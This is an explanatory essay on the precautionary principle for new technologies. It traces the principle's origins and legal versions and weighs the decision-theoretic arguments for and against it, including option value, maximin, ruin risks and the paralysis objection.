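# The precautionary principle for new technologies, and the argument that it diverts attention from other risks

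## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for guarding against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists or measured its size. German officials began to build environmental policy around it in the 1970s. Governments later wrote versions of it into treaties on the sea, the climate and biological diversity. It is now part of the European Union's founding law, and EU officials apply it to food and health as well as pollution. Its supporters think that applying it earlier would have saved many people from asbestos. Its critics think that it blocks useful inventions, and some add that it draws regulators' attention to new, speculative dangers and away from older, greater ones that are still doing harm.

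Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, which works well against a beetle that ruins potato crops. Rats on high doses developed liver tumours in one laboratory study but not in another. Nobody has data on people, since almost nobody has handled the chemical yet, and a proper long-term study would take six years. A regulator must approve the pesticide, refuse it, allow it on a few farms under supervision, or make the company wait for the study.

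The economist Alan Randall, in *Risk and Precaution*, calls this a go/no-go decision on a novel product. He thinks such decisions offer the best opportunity for precaution, because the regulator can still study the product before it spreads. That opportunity was missed with PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals. Evidence of their toxicity dates from the 1930s, but manufacturers kept making them until the 1970s, and cleaning up contaminated sites in the United States has since cost more than $50 billion.

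### From Vorsorge to the European Commission

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means foresight, or provision for the future, and *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) connects it with an older German idea of good household management, in which citizens, firms and the state plan change together. One purpose of West Germany's air-pollution statute of March 1974 was to take precautions against the emergence of harmful effects, according to *Federal Immissions Control Act Event* by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. Two years later the federal government made precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy.

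The principle then appeared in agreements on the North Sea. In 1987 ministers from the surrounding countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous pollutants before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act even with "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", but only against a narrower class of substances, those that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living tissue. Both passages appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a policy paper in which the EU's executive explained how it would use the principle.

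According to Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, the version of the principle accepted by the most states is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed at Rio that, where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government therefore cannot justify inaction by citing unfinished science, but it can still decline to act because the available measures cost too much. Although the United States accepted this wording, American negotiators have insisted on the phrase "precautionary approach" in such agreements, as Randall reports, perhaps because they feared that a "principle" would invite protectionism abroad and lawsuits at home.

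Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists drafted the Wingspread Statement at a three-day meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. No government signed it. According to the text, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The statement omits Rio's qualifiers "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". It also calls for action, whereas the governments at Rio had agreed only that scientific uncertainty was not a reason for inaction. The group meant the principle to apply to all human endeavours, well beyond pollution.

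The founding treaty of the European Community based environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it (the passage is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*). The European Court of Justice helped fill that gap in 1998, when it ruled on the European Commission's ban on exports of British beef because of BSE, or mad cow disease. It held that EU institutions "may take protective measures" before the reality and seriousness of a health risk become fully apparent. National ministers wanted guidelines, trading partners suspected disguised protectionism, and a network of environmental groups was urging the Commission not to hold the principle back for financial reasons, as Agence Europe reported in *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). The Commission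 published its guidelines a week later. They allow officials to invoke the principle when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" about effects that would breach the level of protection the EU has chosen. How officials then respond is a political decision, and they may choose to do nothing.

### Four parts, and two strengths

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes three elements that philosophers have found in most versions of the principle: harm, uncertainty and precautionary action. For regulation it helps to add a fourth, the burden of proof, because regulatory outcomes depend heavily on who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it is never produced.

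| | United Nations, Rio | Wingspread | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that triggers the rule | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment | Effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that breach the chosen level of protection |
| Evidence required | Less than full certainty; no minimum | Less than full proof of cause and effect; no minimum | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern |
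| Response demanded | No delay to cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures, after a look at all the alternatives | Anything from no action to a ban, within set limits |
| Burden of proof | No provision | On the proponent | Case by case; on the producer where the law requires prior approval |

In the weak form of the principle, uncertainty alone is not a reason to refuse protective measures. Rio is the standard example. In the strong form, regulators must restrict an activity that may cause serious harm until its proponent shows that it is safe. People usually cite Wingspread for the strong form. That is a fair reading, but Wingspread does not fully state this requirement. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent without specifying what the proponent must prove or what happens in the meantime. Randall places a middle form between the two, in which plausible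 but uncertain harm justifies intervention without requiring it.

The Commission's version varies in strength from product to product. European law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise, so the regulator with the potato pesticide would be applying something very close to the strong form. If the same molecule were used to coat garden furniture, and no law required approval before sale, public authorities or a consumer group might have to demonstrate the danger themselves. The Commission allowed officials to shift the burden of proof to the producer in particular cases, but refused to make this a general rule.

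German practice divides the burden of proof differently again. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* (2021), the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk in order to act. The party responsible must then refute those indications, but it does not have to answer fears that lack them.

The strong form requires proof of safety, but absolute proof is out of reach. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time put only one substance in its category for chemicals that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. A regulator who held the pesticide company to that standard would approve almost nothing. In practice, "safe" has to mean safe enough to pass a specified set of tests, and the severity of the strong form depends heavily on who writes them.

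### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" covers several states of knowledge. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a history of hazards that regulators were slow to control, uses examples to distinguish them.

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. The agency's example is asbestos from 1965 onward, when researchers knew which diseases the dust caused and roughly how often.

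Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. From 1969, for example, scientists understood that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistant bacteria that would then infect people, but they could not calculate the probability.

Under *ignorance*, people do not even have a full list of what might happen. Before 1974 nobody knew that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, so nobody could ask how probable the damage was.

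A substance can move from one category to another as research proceeds. The agency classifies mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance before 1959. Most decisions fall between the categories. A regulator with two conflicting rat studies, for example, has some idea of the odds, but not a well-supported one.

The difference matters because the legal texts do not cover all three states equally well. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect before they can invoke the principle. The antibiotics meet that condition, but chlorofluorocarbons would not have met it before 1974, because nobody yet suspected a harmful effect. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, has a similar limitation because it requires a list of outcomes, though not their probabilities. The European Environment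 Agency recommends other tools for ignorance, such as long-term monitoring, a diversity of competing technologies, and restrictions based on general properties like persistence. The longer a chemical stays in the environment, the more time there is for unexpected harm to appear. The North Sea ministers used similar reasoning in 1990 when they singled out substances that persist and accumulate.

### False alarms and missed dangers

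The regulator can raise a false alarm by restricting the pesticide when it is harmless, which makes farmers lose crops needlessly, or miss a danger by permitting it when it causes cancer. Regulators can make either mistake less common by changing how much evidence they require, but without better information, reducing missed dangers leads to more false alarms.

The evidence needed to justify a restriction depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the pesticide is harmful, *M* the loss from a missed danger and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Permitting the product has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Restriction has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should restrict once harm is more likely than not. If a missed danger is nine times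 as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, states the general condition that extra precaution is justified when missed dangers are worse than false alarms. The formula supports the critics when false alarms are worse, as they might be with a drug for a fatal disease. Regulators cannot apply the formula under Knightian uncertainty, because nobody knows *p*.

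To find out how often precautionary rules produce false alarms, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various writers had described as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk was not real. Four cases met this definition: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for roughly another third. Some of the rest, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, had never led to regulation.

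Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed dangers and that fear of them is misplaced. The first claim is hard to support from their data. They have shown that the critics' favourite examples are mostly bad ones, but their test makes it hard for a case to count as a false alarm. They exclude cases with unsettled science, some of which may yet prove to be false alarms. A product that regulators kept off the market also leaves little evidence that could later show it was harmless. They also set aside cases in which the original danger was real but the measure against it created a countervailing risk, meaning a new or increased danger of another kind. That is reasonable for counting false alarms, but those are some of the most interesting cases for anyone asking whether precaution does more harm than good. The swine flu programme, one of the four false alarms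 they accept, caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

### Prevention, safety margins and cost-benefit analysis

Prevention deals with known harm. German lawyers distinguish the duty to avert a danger, meaning damage foreseeable with reasonable probability, from *Vorsorge*, which begins earlier. Forbidding a factory to expose its workers to asbestos is prevention today, but it would have been precaution several decades ago, when doctors suspected a link with mesothelioma and had not yet proved it. Randall cites a Dutch estimate that precautionary measures in the 1960s could have saved 34,000 lives in the Netherlands.

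The precautionary principle is easy to confuse with the caution that toxicologists build into their estimates. When they work out an acceptable daily dose from animal studies, they include a safety factor to allow for differences between species and between people. The European Commission treats this as part of scientific risk assessment. The precautionary principle applies later, when assessors have reported that the data will not support a full estimate and political decision-makers must still decide what to do.

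The distinction between precaution and cost-benefit analysis is less clear. In a textbook cost-benefit analysis, analysts give each outcome a money value, weight it by its probability and recommend the option with the highest net value. The participants at Wingspread objected that this gives new products the benefit of the doubt, because analysts tend to count a harm as zero if nobody has yet demonstrated it. Their statement therefore includes no cost test. The governments at Rio kept a limited test by referring to "cost-effective" measures. Economists use that term for measures that reach a given goal at the lowest price, even if the goal is not worth the money. The Commission came closest to the economists' approach. It wanted an economic cost-benefit analysis wherever appropriate and feasible, but insisted that public health should carry more weight than economic considerations and that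 officials may count things with no market price.

### The Commission's limits

Much of the debate over the precautionary principle concerns a version in which any conceivable harm justifies any restriction. This version is also the most open to the charge of paralysis, the objection that a rule against all possible harm forbids every choice, including inaction. The European Commission attached five conditions to precautionary measures, all taken from ordinary risk management.

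- Proportionality. A measure must fit the level of protection that society has chosen and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder means, such as exposure limits, tighter controls or a safer substitute. A total ban remains possible where nothing less would do.
- Non-discrimination. Comparable products receive comparable treatment, whatever their country of origin or method of production.
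- Consistency. Measures should resemble those already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
- Benefits and costs. Officials must compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting, in the short and the long term, and the measure must bring an overall advantage.
- Review. Research continues while the measure is in force, and officials change or withdraw it as the findings require.

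Stirling, who defends the principle, complains that even academic critics pay little attention to the form precaution takes in practice. He is right about those who attack European law as though it consisted of the Wingspread Statement. The consistency condition, for instance, already partly answers the complaint that regulators treat new hazards more harshly than old ones of the same size. Critics of the Wingspread Statement itself have a better case, because its only comparable safeguard is the duty to examine alternatives, including no action.

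Two of these conditions have weaknesses. In the comparison of benefits and costs, the Commission asks for the "most likely" consequences on each side. This is poorly suited to uncertain disasters, because when the chance of catastrophe is small, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. The review condition is weak because a precautionary measure lapses when knowledge improves, not on a fixed date, and a product that nobody may sell generates little knowledge. A temporary restriction is supposed to preserve option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, but it does so only if someone is finding out more. The Commission recognised this problem and proposed that a measure could make the producer responsible for the missing research. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health also require a government that restricts imports on incomplete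 evidence to seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

Enforcement is also loose. The Communication is guidance, and where EU institutions have broad discretion, the courts intervene only if an institution makes a manifest error, misuses its powers or clearly exceeds its discretion. The conditions apply to one measure at a time. Officials who follow all five will weigh the pesticide's harm against the lost potatoes and look for a restriction milder than a ban, but they don't have to consider what other danger the same toxicologists could have spent those six years studying.

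## Why act before the evidence is in

If a regulator makes a pesticide company wait six years for a proper study, farmers lose six years of better harvests, and the study may find nothing wrong. Defenders of precaution give three main reasons for waiting anyway. Waiting keeps open a choice that approval might permanently close. The worst outcome may be bad enough to justify waiting even without an estimate of how likely it is. And a society that keeps taking small risks of total loss will probably suffer such a loss eventually. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which many technologies do not meet.

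### Keeping the choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument from option value in 1974. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies when regulators are uncertain about the outcomes, can expect to learn more later, and have at least one option they could not undo. They should then give the reversible options some extra value. For example, a government can hardly restore a rainforest it has cleared, but if it leaves the forest standing, it can still log it next year.

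Suppose a product yields benefits of 10 a year for two years but has a 15 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, approving it in either year causes an irreversible loss of 100. Approving it now has an expected value of 20 − 15 = 5, so a regulator who had to make a final decision now should approve it.

Suppose a one-year study would show for certain whether the product is harmful. A regulator who waits has an 85 per cent chance of learning that it is safe, and can then approve it and gain the second year's benefit of 10. If the study shows harm, the regulator refuses approval and loses nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which is more than 5.

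If the regulator learns nothing during the year, it still faces the same 15 per cent risk, with only one year of benefits left. Approval is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator refuses and gets zero. Approving at the start would have been better, so the case for delay depends on what the regulator would learn by waiting.

Real studies fall between these extremes. If the study never finds a safe product harmful but sometimes misses a harmful one, waiting is better than immediate approval only if the study detects a harmful product at least 74 per cent of the time. A study that detects harmful products half the time does not justify the year's delay, even though the regulator would learn something from it.

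With a perfect study, waiting is better than approving at once whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 11 per cent. A regulator who considers only approval and refusal would approve up to 20 per cent, which is too soon if the chance of harm lies between those figures. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar result by comparing the expected losses from false alarms and missed dangers. When neither loss greatly exceeds the other, the best policy is to wait and monitor. He recommends learning in the meantime through regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited size and length under official supervision. He thinks they suit general-purpose AI models badly, because nobody can credibly say how large the loss from a mistake would be.

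*Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* (Jeleva and Rossignol, 2019) models a decision-maker who chooses twice and cannot reverse some of the early choices. In the model, precaution is justified more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty. It is also justified more often when the same person makes both decisions, since an official who expects to lose office cannot count on a successor to use what the research finds. Elected decision-makers in the model take precautions less often than would be best for society.

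The burden of proof also affects whether research gets done. A maker who must show that a product is safe before selling it has a reason to pay for studies. If the product counts as safe until others prove it harmful, the maker may prefer not to study its risks. This argument for putting the burden of proof on the proponent does not depend on any special fear of new things. Randall applies the same reasoning to precautionary measures. In his scheme, regulators may act on weaker evidence and against smaller threats when a measure is likely to produce information as well as protection. Approving the potato pesticide for supervised use on a few farms would provide both.

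The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, otherwise a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, based a rule on option value that he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay a premium to keep the power to prevent it later. The premium should have a limit, because an option can cost more than it is worth. The rule also needs to specify which irreversible losses count, since every death and every felled tree is irreversible.

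Irreversibility can favour action as well as delay. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits for better climate science makes an irreversible choice by waiting. Closing coal mines may also be irreversible, if the skills and equipment are gone by the time the government wants them back. Regulators who apply option value have to count both kinds of loss, and either may be larger. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky also argued that people learn about many dangers only by trial and error, so banning some products stops the learning that was supposed to justify the ban.

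Economists have found the general case for flexibility less secure than the two-year example suggests. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good that people enjoy now but that may cause damage later, where science gradually reveals how severe the damage is. The prospect of better science does not necessarily make people consume less in the meantime, because it has two opposing effects. People who will know more later can adjust then, which makes it safer to consume now. But their future consumption will also rise and fall with the findings, and cautious people consume less now to prepare for that uncertainty.

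The second effect is larger only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their risk aversion. For a utility function *u*, prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″ and risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′. In the form of *u* that economists use most often, a single number γ determines both, and the condition holds only when γ is below 1. Many economists assume γ is 1 or more, in which case the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more today.

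This does not overturn the two-year example, where the choice is all or nothing and the loss cannot be undone. It matters more for decisions of degree, such as how much fossil fuel to burn. Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility as uncertainty grows has "a weak economic basis". For example, people facing a more uncertain future may want to leave more wealth for it, which can be a reason to preserve less flexibility.

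### When the worst case should decide

A regulator needs probabilities to calculate option value. Under Knightian uncertainty, where no probabilities are available, some philosophers recommend maximin, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. Maximin is a poor general rule. For example, if one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and another yields 15 and 5, maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first scenario had a probability of 99 per cent, the rejected option would be worth 14.9 on average and the chosen one 6.99.

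The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows.

- Nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, or any probabilities are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
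- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Climate catastrophe, as Catriona McKinnon describes it, plausibly meets all four. She compares two bad outcomes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the climate changes so violently that survival becomes very difficult, if not impossible. She holds that the second outcome is scientifically plausible, although nobody can give its probability. People who have wasted money on precautions can still live decent lives, provided the precautions were not ruinously expensive. McKinnon also argues from justice that if a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible, and if later generations count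 as members, it should avoid the outcome that would leave some of them in misery.

The choice of whether to take an untested drug for a fatal disease doesn't meet the conditions for using maximin. The minimum guaranteed by refusing the drug is death, and patients care a great deal about any gain above that. Maximin also gives them no reason to prefer refusal.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, which fits his conditions less well than he suggests. A family insures its house because it could not bear to lose it and will hardly miss the premium. But insurers have good statistics on house fires, so probabilities are available. The example shows that sensible people give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates ambiguity-aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, from risk-avoidance, the tendency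 to pay more attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution, and that it can justify giving the worst case more weight without giving it all the weight. In the two-year example, a regulator that could not wait might treat the 15 per cent risk as though it were 25 per cent. Approval would then be worth 20 − 25 = −5, and the regulator would refuse.

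That route also avoids the main difficulty with Gardiner's conditions, which is that two of them seem to conflict. Officials must be unable to give the outcomes probabilities, yet able to tell realistic threats from fanciful ones. Calling one threat realistic and another fanciful looks very much like judging the first more probable. The philosopher David Resnik replies that a threat can be plausible, because it fits known mechanisms or resembles earlier cases, without anyone having estimated its probability. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because officials who have sorted threats by how well the evidence supports them have a rough ranking of likelihoods, which they don't use under maximin once a threat counts as plausible.

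Scholars also disagree about whether maximin is the precautionary rule. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about the cause. Adding iron acetate may save the lake but will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals. "Regret" below means the difference between a result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

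| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because a worst outcome of −12 is better than one of −17. Another rule, minimax regret, minimizes the largest possible regret and so favors the chemical. Hansson prefers maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Minimax regret seems closer to what most people would want for the lake, but it requires numerical values for the outcomes, while maximin requires only a ranking.

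*There is no core to precaution* (2009) gives a more radical reply to Gardiner, denying that any single principle captures people's judgements about the central cases. It offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation instead, and argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This argument is a fair warning about the weak and strong forms of the principle, which differ in several respects at once. It is a weaker objection to Gardiner's conditions, which can still be right for the cases they cover.

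Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is less demanding than maximin. Under it, regulators should take special precautions against a catastrophic worst case even if they cannot estimate its probability. Part of his defence requires no new decision rule. People often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, which includes panic and social disruption as well as direct damage. Politicians also put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits arrive decades later. Sunstein allows something closer to maximin under real uncertainty, but he still wants regulators to consider what the precautions cost and whether they have worst cases of their own. This approach is much more sensible than maximin, though it leaves most of the hard judgement to the regulator.

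### Repeated chances of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a strong form of the principle for a narrow class of dangers it calls ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot keep betting, and an extinct species does not come back. The paper requires near-certainty of safety in such cases.

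The argument starts from the way repeated risks accumulate. If an activity carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. After 500 years it is above 99 per cent. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, Read compares this to jumping off a two-storey building. A person may survive one jump, but not an endless series of them.

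Taleb and colleagues argue that even if a particular technology is a single gamble, whatever makes that gamble reasonable will make the next one reasonable too. A society that accepts such gambles one at a time is therefore in effect following a policy of repeated exposure. This is the best part of their case, because it shows why a regulator should not judge each small chance of catastrophe on its own.

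Repeated exposure to a risk makes ruin nearly certain only if the yearly risk does not shrink fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, because engineers learn from experience, the total over all future time is about 2 per cent. Even a constant risk can take a long time to accumulate. A yearly chance of one in ten thousand comes to about 1 per cent over a century and takes some 10,000 years to reach 63 per cent.

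Taleb and colleagues also argue, much less convincingly, that permanent harm is infinite, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. If refusing a technology also carries a tiny chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues try to prevent this by treating some risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But in many of the choices governments face, neither option has such a record. It would be better to treat ruin as an enormous but finite harm, because a smaller chance of it would then be preferable to a larger one.

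Taleb and colleagues accept that most technologies carry no risk of ruin. Asbestos killed a great many people without threatening humanity's survival, and the potato pesticide could do no worse. They therefore invoke their principle only where harm can spread through a whole system and a single event can dominate the total damage. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when a single case can dominate the total. Wealth is an example, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, whereas nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. For local harms, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management. They say that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the proof was complete, but that such a case has to be balanced against other considerations.

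This puts vaccination and small-scale nuclear power outside the principle. A reactor accident does its damage locally, and engineers have studied the risks at length. The principle does apply to genetically modified crops, because they can cross with wild plants and nobody can then separate them. In 2014 almost 90 per cent of the maize and 94 per cent of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, so an undiscovered effect on health would reach nearly everyone. Conventional breeding differs, in their view, because it changes crops slowly and in many separate places, where harmful variants tend to die out before they spread.

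Their argument about this example depends heavily on the word "ruin". They make a reasonable case that modified genes can spread widely and irreversibly. They do not describe how a modified maize plant would cause a global collapse, and they argue that they don't need to, because the relevant dangers may be missing from every existing model. But many things spread around the world without causing a collapse. If the possibility of wide spread is enough to trigger the principle, the principle covers far more than the "limited set of contexts" they intend.

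Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about thirty years without catastrophe, but that record can't rule out a small risk of ruin. Even if the yearly chance of ruin were 9 per cent, there would still be a 6 per cent chance of thirty quiet years. Ruling out small risks requires some understanding of how the harm could or could not happen, and biologists have a good deal of that. Taleb and colleagues dismiss this knowledge too quickly when they compare asking a biologist about these risks to asking a carpenter about roulette.

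They also refuse to weigh the benefits, and compare arguing for the crops as a way to relieve famine with urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. The comparison is fair only if the crops carry a chance of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution an ethical foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier moral philosophers dealt mostly with the effects of actions on people nearby in space and time. Modern technology can alter the conditions of life for people not yet born, and our power to cause such effects has grown faster than our ability to predict them. In Jonas's view, people may risk their own interests, and sometimes those of others, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity. He concluded that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are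 that high, decision-makers should give the bad forecast priority over the good one.

Jonas called this a "heuristic of fear". Besides making people cautious, fear helps them see what they value, which they often discover only when they imagine losing it. His argument requires a reason to think that the gloomy forecast concerns humanity as a whole, but it does not require a probability or the repeated exposure on which Taleb and colleagues rely. It would therefore be badly out of proportion if applied to the pesticide.

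The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm (2002) object to precautionary rules that give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. They argue that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts our picture of the world, and that decisions based on that picture may do more harm than good. The philosopher Stephen John (2010) answers that regulation and ordinary science have different aims. Scientists want to keep false claims out of the body of knowledge, so they demand strong evidence before accepting that a chemical causes cancer. Regulators want to prevent harm and can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

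John's answer works as long as officials distinguish what they believe from what they assume as a precaution. Toxicologists do this when they apply a safety factor, usually 100, without having to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. Problems arise when officials use such cautious figures to compare dangers. If an agency multiplies its estimates for new chemicals by ten and leaves its estimates for old ones unchanged, the figures may still be useful for setting limits on the new chemicals, but they will mislead anyone deciding which chemicals to investigate first.

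## The objection that precaution forbids every choice

Farmers may spray an older and more toxic chemical during the six years the pesticide company has to wait, so the delay may cause serious harm even though it looks cautious. A rule that forbids anything that may cause serious harm therefore seems to forbid the delay as well as the sale.

### Sunstein's argument

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) turned this difficulty into a general objection. He accepts the weak form of the principle but argues against a strong form that requires regulators to act against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the measures are expensive.

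1. Regulating an activity may cause serious harm, and so may leaving it alone.
2. The strong form forbids whatever may cause serious harm.
3. The strong form therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about the danger of such small amounts. The stricter limit might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100, and would cost over $200 million a year.

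Sunstein argues that spending on this scale may itself cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates ranged from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million, so $200 million might cause between four and about 30 deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would lead some people to switch to private wells, where arsenic levels are high. On the worst estimates, 100 people a year would die under the old limit and 30 would die because of the new one. Sunstein does not endorse any figure for deaths from lost income, and he says that researchers dispute whether the effect exists. His argument does not depend on resolving that dispute, because the strong form of the principle also covers unproved harms.

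The first premise is hard to deny for any regulation with large effects. The second is easier to dispute, since laws that use the strong form usually apply it to products and not to the regulations themselves. A law may require a drug company to test a new medicine before selling it, without requiring the regulator to show that the delay is safe. Officials who follow such a law know exactly what to do. But some patients may die waiting for the medicine, and a defender of the law needs a reason not to count those deaths.

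In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel examines two reasons for ignoring the harms that regulation may cause. One is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, just as murder is worse than failing to rescue someone. Steel answers that a government acts when it regulates, so the stronger duty also covers any harm the regulation does. The other reason, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precaution makes sense only in relation to a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel objects that nobody has justified ignoring a plausible and serious effect of the decision. He is right on both points, so Sunstein's argument is better understood as a charge of arbitrariness. Officials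 can get guidance from the strong form of the principle, but only by ignoring some of the possible deaths.

Sunstein thinks people do this without noticing. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the deaths it could have prevented. Many also believe nature is basically benign. People worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They can also forget how improbable a vivid danger is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people probably increased their overall risk by driving further to avoid being shot. When people concentrate on one problem, they often miss a regulation's effects elsewhere.

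This explanation is plausible, though Sunstein does not test it on regulators. He acknowledges that other biases work in the opposite direction. Officials neglect dangers far in the future, and many people are too optimistic about their own risks. The principle might help correct for these biases. Sunstein replies that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides of a decision, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. The principle can therefore help only if officials know which danger they are underrating.

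### Peterson's theorems

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no wording, however careful, can turn the principle into a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems showing that even modest precautionary rules contradict other conditions on rational choice. The stronger theorem uses four conditions, in which "fatal" means bad enough for the principle to apply.

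- Precaution. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the decision-maker should prefer the other. Negligible chances do not count.
- Trade-offs. A better chance of a good ordinary outcome, in place of a mediocre one, can exactly offset some non-negligible rise in the chance of a fatal outcome.
- Dominance. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.
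- Ordering. The decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

No ranking satisfies all four conditions. Peterson concludes that the principle may still be useful in argument, or as a rule about the burden of proof, but not for choosing between options.

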